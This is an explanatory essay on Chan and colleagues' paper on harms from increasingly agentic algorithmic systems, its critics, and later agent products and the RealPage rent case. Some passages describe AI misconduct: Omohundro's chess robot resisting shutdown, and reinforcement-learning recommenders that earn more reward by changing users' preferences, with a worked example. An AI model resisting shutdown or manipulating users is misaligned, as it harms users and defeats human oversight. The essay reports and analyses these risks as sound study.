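# "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" and its answer to the claims that AI risk is speculative and AI is only a tool

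## What does the paper argue, and whom is it answering?

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* is a paper by Alan Chan, Rebecca Salganik, Tegan Maharaj, David Krueger and 18 co-authors. It is about the harm that software may do as it pursues goals with less and less human direction. Fourteen of the 22 authors worked at the University of Cambridge and four at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Chan and colleagues posted a first version in February 2023 and presented the paper that June at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). They make a conceptual argument that draws on other researchers' results, and ran no experiments of their own.

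"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" argues against two common reasons for dismissing worries about advanced AI. The first, the speculative framing, is that these worries are conjecture and draw attention away from harms that are happening now. The second, the tool framing, is that an AI system is an instrument, and the people who design and use it control what it does. Both views have serious defenders and stronger arguments than these one-sentence summaries suggest.

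### Two fields of research

FATE is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in algorithmic systems. Much of it deals with fairly ordinary decisions about people. FAccT, the field's main conference, lists access to credit, insurance, healthcare, parole, social security and immigration among the decisions that algorithms now make or inform, and warns of entrenched bias and weakened accountability. In a typical FATE project, an audit, researchers test a deployed system and document whom it fails. Audits have pushed some designers to reduce the harm their systems do. FATE researchers also write a good deal about power and about the marginalised groups that algorithmic errors tend to harm most. The field is sizeable, and FAccT (2026) reported a record 985 full paper submissions, up from 812.

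AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and much of it concerns the possibility that people will lose control of such systems. In an influential argument, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro reasoned that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring money or staying switched on, will help a machine achieve whatever final goal it has. His example was a chess robot that resists anyone who tries to unplug it, because it can't play chess while unplugged. Some people in and around the field think the worst outcome is human extinction. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that put this risk beside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

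Chan and colleagues borrow from AI safety research, including Omohundro's reasoning, but they wrote for FATE researchers. They presented the paper at FAccT, the FATE conference, and described it as continuing FATE's efforts to anticipate harms. The topic was not an obvious fit there. An undated FAccT call for papers on the listing site MyHuiban excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns", though that wording may not have applied in 2023. They also narrowed their claim, stating that the paper is not about the consciousness or moral agency of machines and making no case about human extinction.

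### The speculative framing

The best-known statement of the claim that AI risk is speculative appeared a few weeks after the paper's first version, so Chan and colleagues cannot have been replying to it. That statement followed an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They described a race to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, including that of Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio. The request was narrower than some coverage implied. In its *FAQs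 about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market.

The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper on the costs and biases of large language models. On 31 March its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published an objection to the letter through DAIR, a research institute for AI ethics. According to the summary on DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do. The harms they list in passages reprinted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* include exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated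 in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their support for watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

This reasoning assumes only that present harms are certain, that attention and regulatory effort are limited, and that talk of powerful machine minds steers both towards the wrong things. It does not require anyone to show that future systems will be harmless. Mitchell also made a moral point, telling Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender took the same position on the extinction statement in May. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s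 dangers* (2023) quotes her as urging concern for the "real harms" that companies do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet".

Someone can accept all of that and still think the next generation of systems deserves study, particularly if its harms resemble the present ones. Here the four authors and Chan and colleagues agree more than the quarrel over the letter suggests, and both list concentration of power as a harm. They disagree more sharply over another paragraph of the reply, which Axbom (2023) reproduced. In it, the four authors come close to saying that AI is only a tool when they complain that inflated language about AI "misattributes agency" and place accountability "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

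### The tool framing

Chan and colleagues name their opponents on the claim that AI is only a tool. They quote *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), in which Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo wrote that how computational artefacts behave "is in the control of the humans that design them". Johnson and Verdicchio accepted that programmers can't always predict what their programs will do, though the quoted sentence alone might suggest otherwise. They imagine a program that buys shares in the best available company and settles ties with a random number. Nobody, including the designer, can say in advance which of two equally good companies it will pick.

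Johnson and Verdicchio argue that designers still fix the range of things a system can do. A Roomba robot vacuum takes an unpredictable path across the floor, but it will never climb the wall, because it lacks the parts. They extend this to software that learns. Microsoft had to take a Twitter bot offline after it picked up racial slurs from other users. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that the bot was surprising only in the content of its tweets and did not learn to use internet banking. In their sense, designers control a system if they set the bounds of its behaviour, even if they cannot foresee each act.

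Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that people are responsible for what AI systems do. They coined the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the habit of overlooking the people who fund, program, install and monitor an AI system. In one of their examples, Omohundro's chess robot, if the robot can kill a person trying to unplug it, then somebody gave it the sensors and moving parts to do so and placed it among chess players, and that person must answer for the result. They call the possibility of radically different machines "neither probable nor improbable, but simply unknown". In a companion paper, *AI Anxiety*, they describe many public warnings about uncontrolled AI as "alarmist and unrealistic". So they also hold a version of the view that AI risk is speculative, which tends to accompany the view that AI is only a tool.

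Chan and colleagues reject the idea that developers have full control, but they accept nearly everything Johnson and Verdicchio say about responsibility. They write that calling a system agentic in no way moves moral responsibility from people to the system. The two sides also differ little on what AI is. Johnson and Verdicchio define AI research as the design of artefacts that can reach a goal "without having their course of action fully specified by a human programmer", which is close to one of the characteristics by which Chan and colleagues measure agency. The two sides still disagree about whether the bounds a designer sets amount to control when a system works out its own methods and acts in an open-ended environment.

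The slogan most often attached to this dispute comes from a 2023 news item by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), not from the paper. CHAI is a Berkeley research group to which co-author Micah Carroll belonged. Its news item asks whether AI systems are "just another tool" and gives the authors' answer as "not when we give them agency!" The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, which supports a more gradual view: "tool" describes a system less and less well as its agency increases, but does not suddenly stop applying at any point.

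### The argument in outline

Chan and colleagues start by treating agency as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. They can then ask whether machines are becoming more agentic without settling whether any present machine is "really" an agent.

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" rejects the claim that AI is only a tool. Its main evidence is reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. At each step the program, which researchers call the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to a high total reward over time. This total is usually a weighted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next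 reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more later rewards count, so a program trained with a high γ can learn to accept a loss now for a gain later. The designer chooses the reward and the training method, but the program has to find the actions.

Chan and colleagues write that before 2013, reinforcement learning worked mainly in a few simple settings. Combining it with deep neural networks then produced superhuman play in several board and video games. By 2022 Cicero, a system that joined such methods to a language model, had reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game that players win partly by negotiating in ordinary language. The paper treats deployment separately from development, since a system that stays in the laboratory harms few people. As examples of deployment, it cites Google's use of reinforcement learning to control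 data-centre cooling and Amazon's use of it in its supply chain.

Chan and colleagues' most important example is the recommender system, the software that decides which videos, songs or posts a user sees. A simple recommender predicts how likely the user is to click on each item and ranks the most likely first. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning treats the user as its environment. Each recommendation is an action, the user's response supplies the reward, and the aim is a high total reward over a long period of use. Such a system can therefore increase its reward by changing what the user wants. Meta, YouTube and Spotify had all used such recommenders in live products, and Chan and colleagues remark that "such systems are not speculative". This is their most direct reply to the claim that AI risk is speculative. It establishes that the systems exist but not that they cause the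 harm in question, and Chan and colleagues concede that nobody yet had a practical way to measure that harm on real platforms.

Chan and colleagues then give five reasons to expect systems to keep becoming more agentic. Companies can save labour with more agentic systems and may get better solutions from them. Armed forces fear that a rival will move first. Researchers and their institutions want discoveries and prestige. Regulators had put few obstacles in the way. Finally, agency may emerge as models become more capable in general, without anyone having designed it in. The paper presents these reasons as raising its authors' "subjective likelihood" that systems will become more agentic. They expect existing methods, given more data and computing power, to yield systems "appreciably more agentic" than those of early 2023, but they expressly do not claim that systems far more agentic than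 those already in development will arrive soon.

A FATE reader might object that this makes technology sound inevitable and so excuses the people who build it. The Stochastic Parrots authors made that complaint about the pause letter, insisting that the race to build larger systems is no "preordained path". Chan and colleagues had anticipated the objection and largely agree with it. They write that if people hand important decisions to machines, that will be the result of collective human choices. In their view, one can campaign to ban a use of AI and also study how to limit the damage in case the campaign fails.

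The remaining premise is that certain harms grow with agency. These are harms that spread through society and appear late, a loss of collective power over important decisions, and harms that nobody has yet identified. The conclusion is that researchers should work on anticipating such harms now. Audits, the usual FATE method, typically need a deployed system to examine, and by then a slow and widely spread harm may be hard to undo.

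The paper's conclusion is weaker than the one the pause letter's signatories drew, and it needs weaker premises. It could still hold despite considerable doubt about how fast agency will rise, as long as the rise is plausible and the harms are serious. It does not by itself settle how much effort to divert from present harms to anticipating future ones, the question the Stochastic Parrots authors press hardest. Chan and colleagues reduce this conflict by proposing work that FATE researchers already know how to do. They suggest simulations and small studies before release, along with the standardised documentation of data and models that FATE researchers developed. On regulation, they go further and discuss limits on computing power, a regulator that would approve algorithms as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and a threshold of agency above which a system could not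 be used in fields such as finance, health care or criminal justice.

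## Is a system with more agency still just a tool?

Chan and colleagues don't say where agency begins, because the word has too many meanings in philosophy, psychology and sociology for one definition to satisfy everyone. They use their four characteristics to describe agency only in algorithmic systems, not in humans.

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal set by its operators or designers without concrete instructions for reaching it. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it had been designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. The words "as if" mean that an observer can judge the behaviour without deciding whether the system wants anything. Long-term planning covers making decisions that depend on one another over time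 and predicting far ahead.

The paper's example is a literature review, a summary of the published research on a subject. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses which results to open, reads the papers, looks through their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A person gives a more agentic system only the topic, and it looks through the related work online by itself. WebGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to browse the web, could already do this to some extent.

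The second system is higher on all four characteristics. The user gives it a topic and no procedure, and it opens pages without anyone clicking. Its behaviour makes sense as an attempt to produce a finished review, and its later searches can depend on the results of earlier ones. Chan and colleagues write that the user would not need "(or be able to)" specify which papers are relevant, so the user is spared the work of choosing papers but also loses control over which ones are used.

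### Autonomy, bugs and delegation

Autonomy is easy to confuse with agency. Chan and colleagues use a definition of autonomy from robotics, the ability to run for a long time without a human operator, and say it corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Many factory robots are autonomous in this sense, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so the paper concludes that they "are autonomous but do not have agency". That conclusion is too strong because agency is a matter of degree, and the robots should have a little rather than none. The reason is also odd, because none of the four characteristics of agency measures how far a system's effects spread. A better reason to rate these robots low on agency is that engineers usually specify their movements in detail, which makes them low on underspecification.

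Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook uses "autonomy" differently, to mean how much an agent relies on what it has learned rather than on its designer's prior knowledge. That meaning is closer to underspecification. Because "autonomy" is used in both senses, it made sense to split the term up.

Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from bugs, which are another reason people may not fully control their software. A bug is a mistake by the designers, but an agentic system can surprise its designers even when they have made no mistake. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in one game baffled onlookers. It was a good move, and nobody had programmed it.

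FATE researchers had long studied automated decision-making, in which software makes decisions or carries out policies without human intervention. A program that stops someone's benefits has a direct impact, but it applies a fixed formula that officials wrote. Chan and colleagues are more interested in systems that receive a task without low-level instructions and can act for long periods in open-ended environments. They explain that FATE researchers had not concentrated on these systems because the systems had "not yet seen widespread public deployment". That explanation fits poorly with the paper's reliance elsewhere on recommender systems already in use at Meta and YouTube.

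Chan and colleagues use "agent" in a sense closest to that of principal-agent theory in economics, which deals with delegation. For example, shareholders (the principal) leave a company to a manager (the agent), who acts for them, perhaps for years, without being told how to do the job. Problems arise because the manager knows things the shareholders don't and has somewhat different incentives. In the cases Chan and colleagues discuss, people delegate to software. Software has no salary or ambition, but its training may reward behaviour that differs from what people wanted.

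### What the scale can rank

The scores below, from 0 to 5, are invented for illustration, and the paper contains none. The research agent is the system that writes the literature review. The chat adviser helps someone plan a career change over several months but leaves every step to that person.

| System (invented scores) | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
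|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Research agent | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Factory robot | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Chat adviser | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The research agent scores at least as high as the search engine in every column, so it is more agentic under any weighting. The ranking of the robot and the adviser depends on how the scores are combined. The robot scores higher on directness of impact and the adviser on underspecification, and adding up the scores gives each of them 10. Counting directness double puts the robot ahead by 15 to 11, while counting underspecification double puts the adviser ahead by 14 to 11. Addition may also be the wrong operation, since Chan and colleagues think the characteristics matter especially in combination. Multiplying the scores is one way to reflect that, and it puts the adviser ahead by 24 to 15. The paper gives no weights, no rule for combining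 the characteristics and no units for any of them, so it provides no basis for choosing among these answers.

This complicates the proposal to bar systems above a threshold of agency from fields such as finance, because a single threshold requires agency to be expressed as a single number. A regulator could instead set a separate limit for each characteristic, but would still have to measure each one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements are missing, call for researchers to develop them, and point to early work on planning and goal-directedness.

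### Can agency increase?

Some critics think that no measurement could fill this gap. In *Agents without Agency*, a 2025 conference paper from the University of Warwick, Timaite and Castelle criticise Chan and colleagues for treating agency as something an individual system has more or less of. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another, and sometimes to things, and that it can vary with the observer and the setting. In one study they cite, some people who talked to a chatbot found it agentic and others did not. On this view, it makes no sense to say that a machine's agency is increasing, though more people may be treating machines as agents.

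The 2023 paper already answers much of this. It defines "agency" narrowly for its own purposes, and the comparison between the search engine and the research agent would still hold if a different word were used. People who disagree about whether the research agent is really an agent can still agree that it opens web pages by itself.

The paper's account is also less individualist than Timaite and Castelle claim. They write that it treats agency as independent of social context, but directness of impact depends on whether somebody has put a person in the loop. The same model would score lower in an office where staff approve each action than in one where they don't. Timaite and Castelle grant in a footnote that principal-agent theory is also about a relationship, though they add that it covers only delegation.

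They have a stronger case when they object that a single scale turns differences in kind into differences in amount, and the examples of the robot and the adviser show why. Chan and colleagues establish that one system can exceed another in four respects, but not that these are four amounts of one thing, as the phrase "increasing agency" suggests.

Computer scientists are having a similar dispute. Abel and colleagues, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), split agency into four properties and argue that each depends on an arbitrary choice by whoever is judging, such as where to draw the boundary between a system and its environment. For the research agent, the boundary could contain only the language model or also include the web browser. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property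 of a perspective rather than of a system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and reserves genuine agency for systems capable of the highest. Some arbitrariness need not undermine Chan and colleagues' comparisons if people draw the boundary the same way for both systems, but their paper doesn't say how to draw it.

Another complaint is that "agent" no longer means anything in particular. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares two papers from a prominent AI conference, both about "agents". One links several language models together to make medical decisions, and the other trains agents by reinforcement learning on tasks such as hide and seek. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned as early as 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

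Bent keeps the idea of a spectrum but counts a system as an agent only if it measurably changes its environment, pursues goals through several steps and keeps track of the state of its surroundings. Bent then rates qualifying systems at one of three levels on each of five dimensions, including learning and adaptation, which is not among the 2023 paper's four characteristics. A simple chatbot doesn't qualify, but an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner does, at the lowest level for goals and the middle one for autonomy. Bent also prefers the word "agenticness", because "agency" suggests acting meaningfully within a social or moral framework.

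Chan and colleagues partly answer this complaint by spelling out which characteristics they mean. They set no minimum, though, and someone drafting a law may need one. Bent places many recommender systems below the minimum, yet recommenders are the 2023 paper's most important example. Chan and colleagues cite research by co-author David Krueger and others on how even a simple predictive algorithm, depending on its training, may shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. A minimum could exclude such a system. Bent's levels are also qualitative, and Bent leaves quantitative measures to future research, so two and a half years after the first version of the 2023 paper there was still no agreed way to rank the robot and the adviser.

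### Two uses of the word "tool"

People who call AI a tool may want to reassure others about risk, because software, like a hammer, does what its user makes it do. Or they may want to keep the blame on the makers, because a tool can't be held responsible for harm. Chan and colleagues reject the first argument but agree that the makers are responsible.

Chan and colleagues use an analogy from employment law to show that a system can have agency while its developer remains responsible for the harm it causes. If an employer carelessly hires an unsuitable person who then hurts a customer, a court can hold the employer liable for negligent hiring, even if the employer did not control the person's every movement. A company can likewise be responsible for releasing a system that it could not fully control. Chan and colleagues add that blaming individuals is not enough, because economic incentives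 and company culture also push developers to release such systems.

If anything, the analogy understates the company's responsibility, because a program, unlike an employee, is built by the company and can't share the blame. Negligence can also be hard to prove. The injured person generally has to show that the employer should have seen the danger, and nobody has yet identified some of the harms that concern Chan and colleagues. AI Myths, a website by Daniel Leufer that debunks misconceptions about AI, describes strict product liability, which avoids this problem by making a supplier liable for harm from its product even if the supplier wasn't careless.

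Chan and colleagues also found the claim that AI agency is a myth on Leufer's site. One of the site's examples is the headline "AI can now design cities, but should we let it?" Researchers had used machine learning to analyse which pictures of streets people found beautiful, and to edit the ugly ones. When the story mentions the researchers, a reader can ask whose taste they surveyed. Mozilla Foundation's *Debunking 8 Harmful Myths About AI*, which summarises the site, calls AI "a tool used by people" and warns that the agency myth diffuses accountability.

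Chan and colleagues write that they "strongly agree" with all this and "reach the opposite conclusion". They think AI agency is real, and that people who rule it out in advance will not notice when they are giving up their own. The two positions are closer than that suggests. AI Myths attacks the idea of a machine that acts of its own accord and on its own desires, which Chan and colleagues do not assert. The street-picture program would also score low on their scale, because it only edits pictures and people would have to act on them. The two positions differ over systems like the research agent. "A student used a program to write a review" mentions the human's role but omits that the program chose the papers.

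Timaite and Castelle doubt that anyone can separate agency from accountability just by saying so. For them, an agent is someone whom others praise or blame and expect to give reasons. All six definitions of an agent they examined from 1990s AI research included control over behaviour, but only one included any element of accountability. They argue that the concept is meaningless without accountability. They also think companies could benefit from the confusion, because a company could blame its "agent" for failures. They warn of "agency washing", in which companies would use legal personhood for AI systems to avoid liability, although they think the law is unlikely to grant such personhood in the near future.

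Some philosophical work supports distinguishing agency from moral responsibility. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) sets out an account by Christian List and Philip Pettit on which even a simple robot is an agent, because it represents its surroundings, has a goal and acts when the surroundings don't match the goal. To be morally responsible, an agent must also face a choice between right and wrong, be capable of judging it, and have enough control to act on that judgement. Dai argues that AI systems fail this test, often for lack of control. On this account, then, an AI system can be an agent without being morally responsible. Dai does not think this settles the matter, and describes a rival view on which agency means deciding in accordance with one's own desires, so that AI is not an agent at all.

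The two sides cite little evidence about how people react to the word, but what they cite is mildly reassuring. Chan and colleagues mention a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents tended to hold the developers morally responsible. Timaite and Castelle cite an experiment suggesting that when a robot does harm, people look for a human to hold accountable. Neither study shows what a company's lawyers might achieve in court, and Timaite and Castelle name no case in which the tactic has worked.

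The 2023 paper's vocabulary spread to AI companies. Staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI cited the paper in their own work, and an OpenAI white paper presented "agenticness" as a potentially helpful property. Chan and colleagues say that agency does not shift responsibility, but companies don't have to say so in their marketing, and the paper proposes no liability rule to enforce the principle. Timaite and Castelle favour licensing and point to California, which has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate.

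### Goals from outside

Two years after Chan and colleagues spoke at FAccT, Rehak (2025) defended the claim that AI is only a tool at the same conference, in *AI Narrative Breakdown*. Rehak argues that an agent needs its own intentions, an internal representation of its situation and a moment of conscious decision, and must ultimately bear responsibility. AI systems, on this account, get their aims from outside, behave deterministically unless developers deliberately build in randomness, and are adjusted by their makers when they fail. Rehak concludes that they have no meaningful agency, and that talk of independent agents diverts attention from the organisations that deploy them.

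Chan and colleagues' argument does not require software to set its own purposes, since their definition of underspecification assumes that operators or designers provide the goal. Rehak accepts something very like underspecification. He explains that engineers first called machines "autonomous" when the machines gained some flexibility in how they carried out their tasks, and he describes such systems as pursuing their given tasks "dynamically". He also grants that AI can have unintended side-effects and that its controllability needs monitoring. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which systems should be called "agents".

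Rehak writes that the questions AI raises for organisations are not fundamentally different from those raised by cement, differential equations or sniffer dogs, but the comparison with dogs helps the other side. A sniffer dog works for a purpose its handler chose, and the police answer for what it does. But the handler does not tell it how to follow a scent, and it may bite someone. The dog is therefore a tool in the sense that its owner is responsible for it, but not in the sense that it does only what its owner makes it do. Cement is a tool in both senses.

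Rehak's point about repairs has some force, since makers who can correct a system keep some control over it. But they have to notice the failure first, and the harms that Chan and colleagues emphasise are slow and spread over many people. The 2023 paper is weaker on what to do after a failure that everyone has noticed. Rehak attributes the high-frequency trading crashes of 2012 to complex randomness or error. Chan and colleagues insist that agency is different from a bug, but they give investigators no test for which of the two caused such a crash. The company that built the system would have good reason to blame agency.

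## Were the predicted systems and harms speculative?

### What companies built

When Chan and colleagues predicted more agentic systems, they had only early examples of software that could do tasks on a computer for its user. The startup Adept was developing ACT-1, which could "purportedly" find and buy an item online after a single typed command. AutoGPT chained calls to GPT-4 to carry out a larger task, and plug-ins connected ChatGPT to Gmail and a web browser. OpenAI released GPT-4 after the paper's first version appeared, so Chan and colleagues must have added AutoGPT while revising it.

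"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" gave five reasons to expect systems to become more agentic: profit, military advantage, curiosity and prestige, weak regulation, and agency that emerges unplanned. On military advantage, the paper quoted a British defence strategy that called AI an area of "geostrategic competition" but set no special oversight for more agentic systems. On curiosity, it quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2015 that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", although he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. The EU's draft AI Act sorted systems by the data they used and the setting they worked in, so the paper noted that it did not cover the development of agentic systems as such. One example of unplanned agency was a finding that language models are much better at reasoning through a series of steps, a skill useful in long tasks, if the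 user adds "let's think step-by-step". Developers had trained these models only to predict the next piece of text.

Most of these reasons explain why people would want to build agentic systems, or why nobody would stop them, but they don't show that anyone could build them. For evidence that it was possible, Chan and colleagues relied on scaling laws, which are measured relationships that predict how a model's performance improves as developers add data and computing power. Researchers had found such laws for language models and reinforcement learning, and had started looking for them in robotics. Predicting "appreciably more agentic" systems from these laws took some guesswork, because a scaling law predicts a model's score on a particular metric and nobody had a metric for agency.

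By late 2026 ordinary people could buy what Adept had been developing. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, that September. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that they are always on and that each has its own computer in the cloud. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for a command, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, and one from the startup Instinct do much the same. These agents can reach emails, logins and calendar events, among other things (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one and offered them in Britain and the European Economic Area for the first time.

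The forecast was therefore right, and probably too cautious, but it's harder to say whether it was right for the reasons given. Scale alone was not enough to release Dots widely, since OpenAI's head of consumer ChatGPT had said that would take a breakthrough in computing efficiency, which the company now says it has made. Profit also worked differently from the way the paper describes. OpenAI is releasing agents because it hopes for profits and has competitors, but the savings from automation have yet to cover its costs, and Forlini cites a report that the company expects to burn through $45 billion in cash this year.

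### Objections to the forecast

One reason to doubt the forecast in 2023 was that much deployed AI did not work. Deborah Raji and colleagues had documented systems that broke in unfamiliar conditions, lacked safety features or were built for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a person's appearance. If agentic systems failed like this, customers might refuse to buy them. Chan and colleagues accepted that the failures were real and hoped they would lead to restrictions, because the harm falls disproportionately on marginalised people. But they thought hype and investment would outweigh these pressures, and noted that companies had repeatedly released systems that then failed.

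The paper's reply holds up well. It also shows why unreliability does little to support the claim that the risks are speculative, since a company may release a faulty system anyway and that system can do harm. Such harm may have little to do with agency, though, because a program that can't do its job is low on underspecification, the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do so.

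Critics could also call the forecast techno-deterministic because it makes technology sound inevitable. This way of thinking can excuse developers and lead people to overlook the social and cultural causes of harm. Chan and colleagues conceded that preparing for a technology, even while opposing it, may make it look inevitable, and proposed only that researchers frame their work carefully. They did not always do so themselves, since elsewhere in the paper they expect technical barriers to be "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy".

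The launch of Dots was neither clearly inevitable nor clearly a free choice. Less than a day earlier, TechSpot reports, OpenAI had delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, so the company could evidently hold a product back. It still launched always-on agents using the older GPT-6 Astra.

### Rent-setting software

The harms need a stricter test than the systems do. For the paper's argument to hold, a harm must have occurred and must also grow with agency. One way to check the second condition is to imagine the same product with the same customers and owners but less agency, and ask whether the harm would shrink.

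Chan and colleagues define a systemic harm as one that is pervasively embedded in society, and a delayed harm as one whose cause takes effect only after some time. Both kinds can come from decisions that look trivial. In a hypothetical case, a tenant may never notice paying an extra $20 a month, but a million tenants would together pay an extra $240 million a year. As an example, the paper cites a 2022 investigation by the journalist Heather Vogell and colleagues, which suggested that a single algorithm might have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States.

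The algorithm belonged to RealPage, a Texas company that sells pricing software to landlords. According to the Justice Department, the software set rents using private information that competing landlords had shared. It also had features that limited price cuts and aligned competitors' prices, and RealPage hosted meetings at which rival property managers exchanged sensitive information.

Renters began suing in late 2022. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes a wave of class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements creating a $359,925,000 fund for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court had not decided who was right,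 according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

The federal government's case produced no such decision either. Its proposed settlement of November 2025 included no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) noted. RealPage accepted three years of monitoring and limits on its use of data. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* thought the deal gave "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". Some litigation continues. In July 2026 a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C. could seek fines and court orders but not compensation for residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. In the city of Washington's separate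 case, the judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

The defendants settled for nearly $360 million, which suggests that they saw a serious risk of losing. The settlements do not establish how much the software raised rents. But landlords were already using the software in 2023, and tenants were already suing over it, so the example was not speculative.

Agency explains little of this case. ProPublica, which published the 2022 investigation, describes the software as recommending how much to charge, which leaves a landlord between the program and the tenant. The terms the Justice Department proposed also show that it saw the pooling of information among competitors as the problem. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data when its software calculates a rent, train its models on private data only if that data is at least 12 months old, and avoid modelling any area smaller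 than a state. It would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts. None of these terms would make the software less agentic. A committee of landlords with a spreadsheet could have done similar damage if it had covered enough of the market.

Chan and colleagues did not claim otherwise. The case supports their point that even low-stakes systems can cause widespread harm, but not the further claim that such harm increases with agency. More agency could still matter in future. A system that set rents by itself and learned from the results might discover from advertised prices alone that rivals cut their rents whenever it does. It could then keep rents high without the private data that the settlement restricts.

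### Recommenders that change their users

The case for blaming agency is much stronger for recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the incentive to change users' preferences depends on long-term planning. Suppose a recommender earns an average reward of 0.5 per session by showing someone videos that suit their current tastes. It could instead show two sessions of videos that earn only 0.2 each but change the person's tastes, so that every later session earns 0.8.

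Let γ be the weight on later rewards, as before. Leaving the person's tastes alone gives a total reward of 0.5/(1 − γ), and changing them gives 0.2 + 0.2γ + 0.8γ²/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.5, the totals are 1.0 and 0.7, so leaving the person alone gives more reward. With γ at 0.9, they are 5.0 and 6.86, so changing the person gives more. The two totals are equal at a γ of about 0.71. The incentive to change the person appears because the system gives more weight to later rewards. The company, the audience and the definition of the reward stay the same, and nobody has asked for manipulation.

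Chan and colleagues cite three groups of researchers who found incentives of this kind, two of which included co-authors of the 2023 paper. Such incentives may not lead to harm, because training may fail to find the strategy it rewards or people may resist it. The damage from such planning was still an inference in 2023.

The broader evidence on social media does not fill this gap. Chan and colleagues mention mental illness, political polarisation and fake news, but acknowledge that the evidence for many of these effects is mixed. They recommend caution mainly because of scale, as Facebook alone had almost three billion users. They also note that many of these harms don't involve algorithms trained to act over long periods. A feed that only ranks posts by how likely users are to click on them can also spread fake news.

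A platform could separate the two explanations by randomly giving some users a recommender with a high γ and others one with a low γ, then comparing how their tastes change. Outsiders can't easily run that experiment, because the company controls the recommender and holds the data. They would also have to decide which changes count as harm, since a music app that leads someone to love jazz has changed their preferences too.

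### Loss of collective power

Chan and colleagues use "collective self-governance" for the ability of a community of any size to decide together how to run itself. They describe two ways of losing it. In one, power passes from people to systems. A government might deliberately hand over a decision such as tax policy, or many organisations might each delegate a little more because it suits them. Gradual delegation is harder to prevent because the danger may never be large enough to worry any single organisation.

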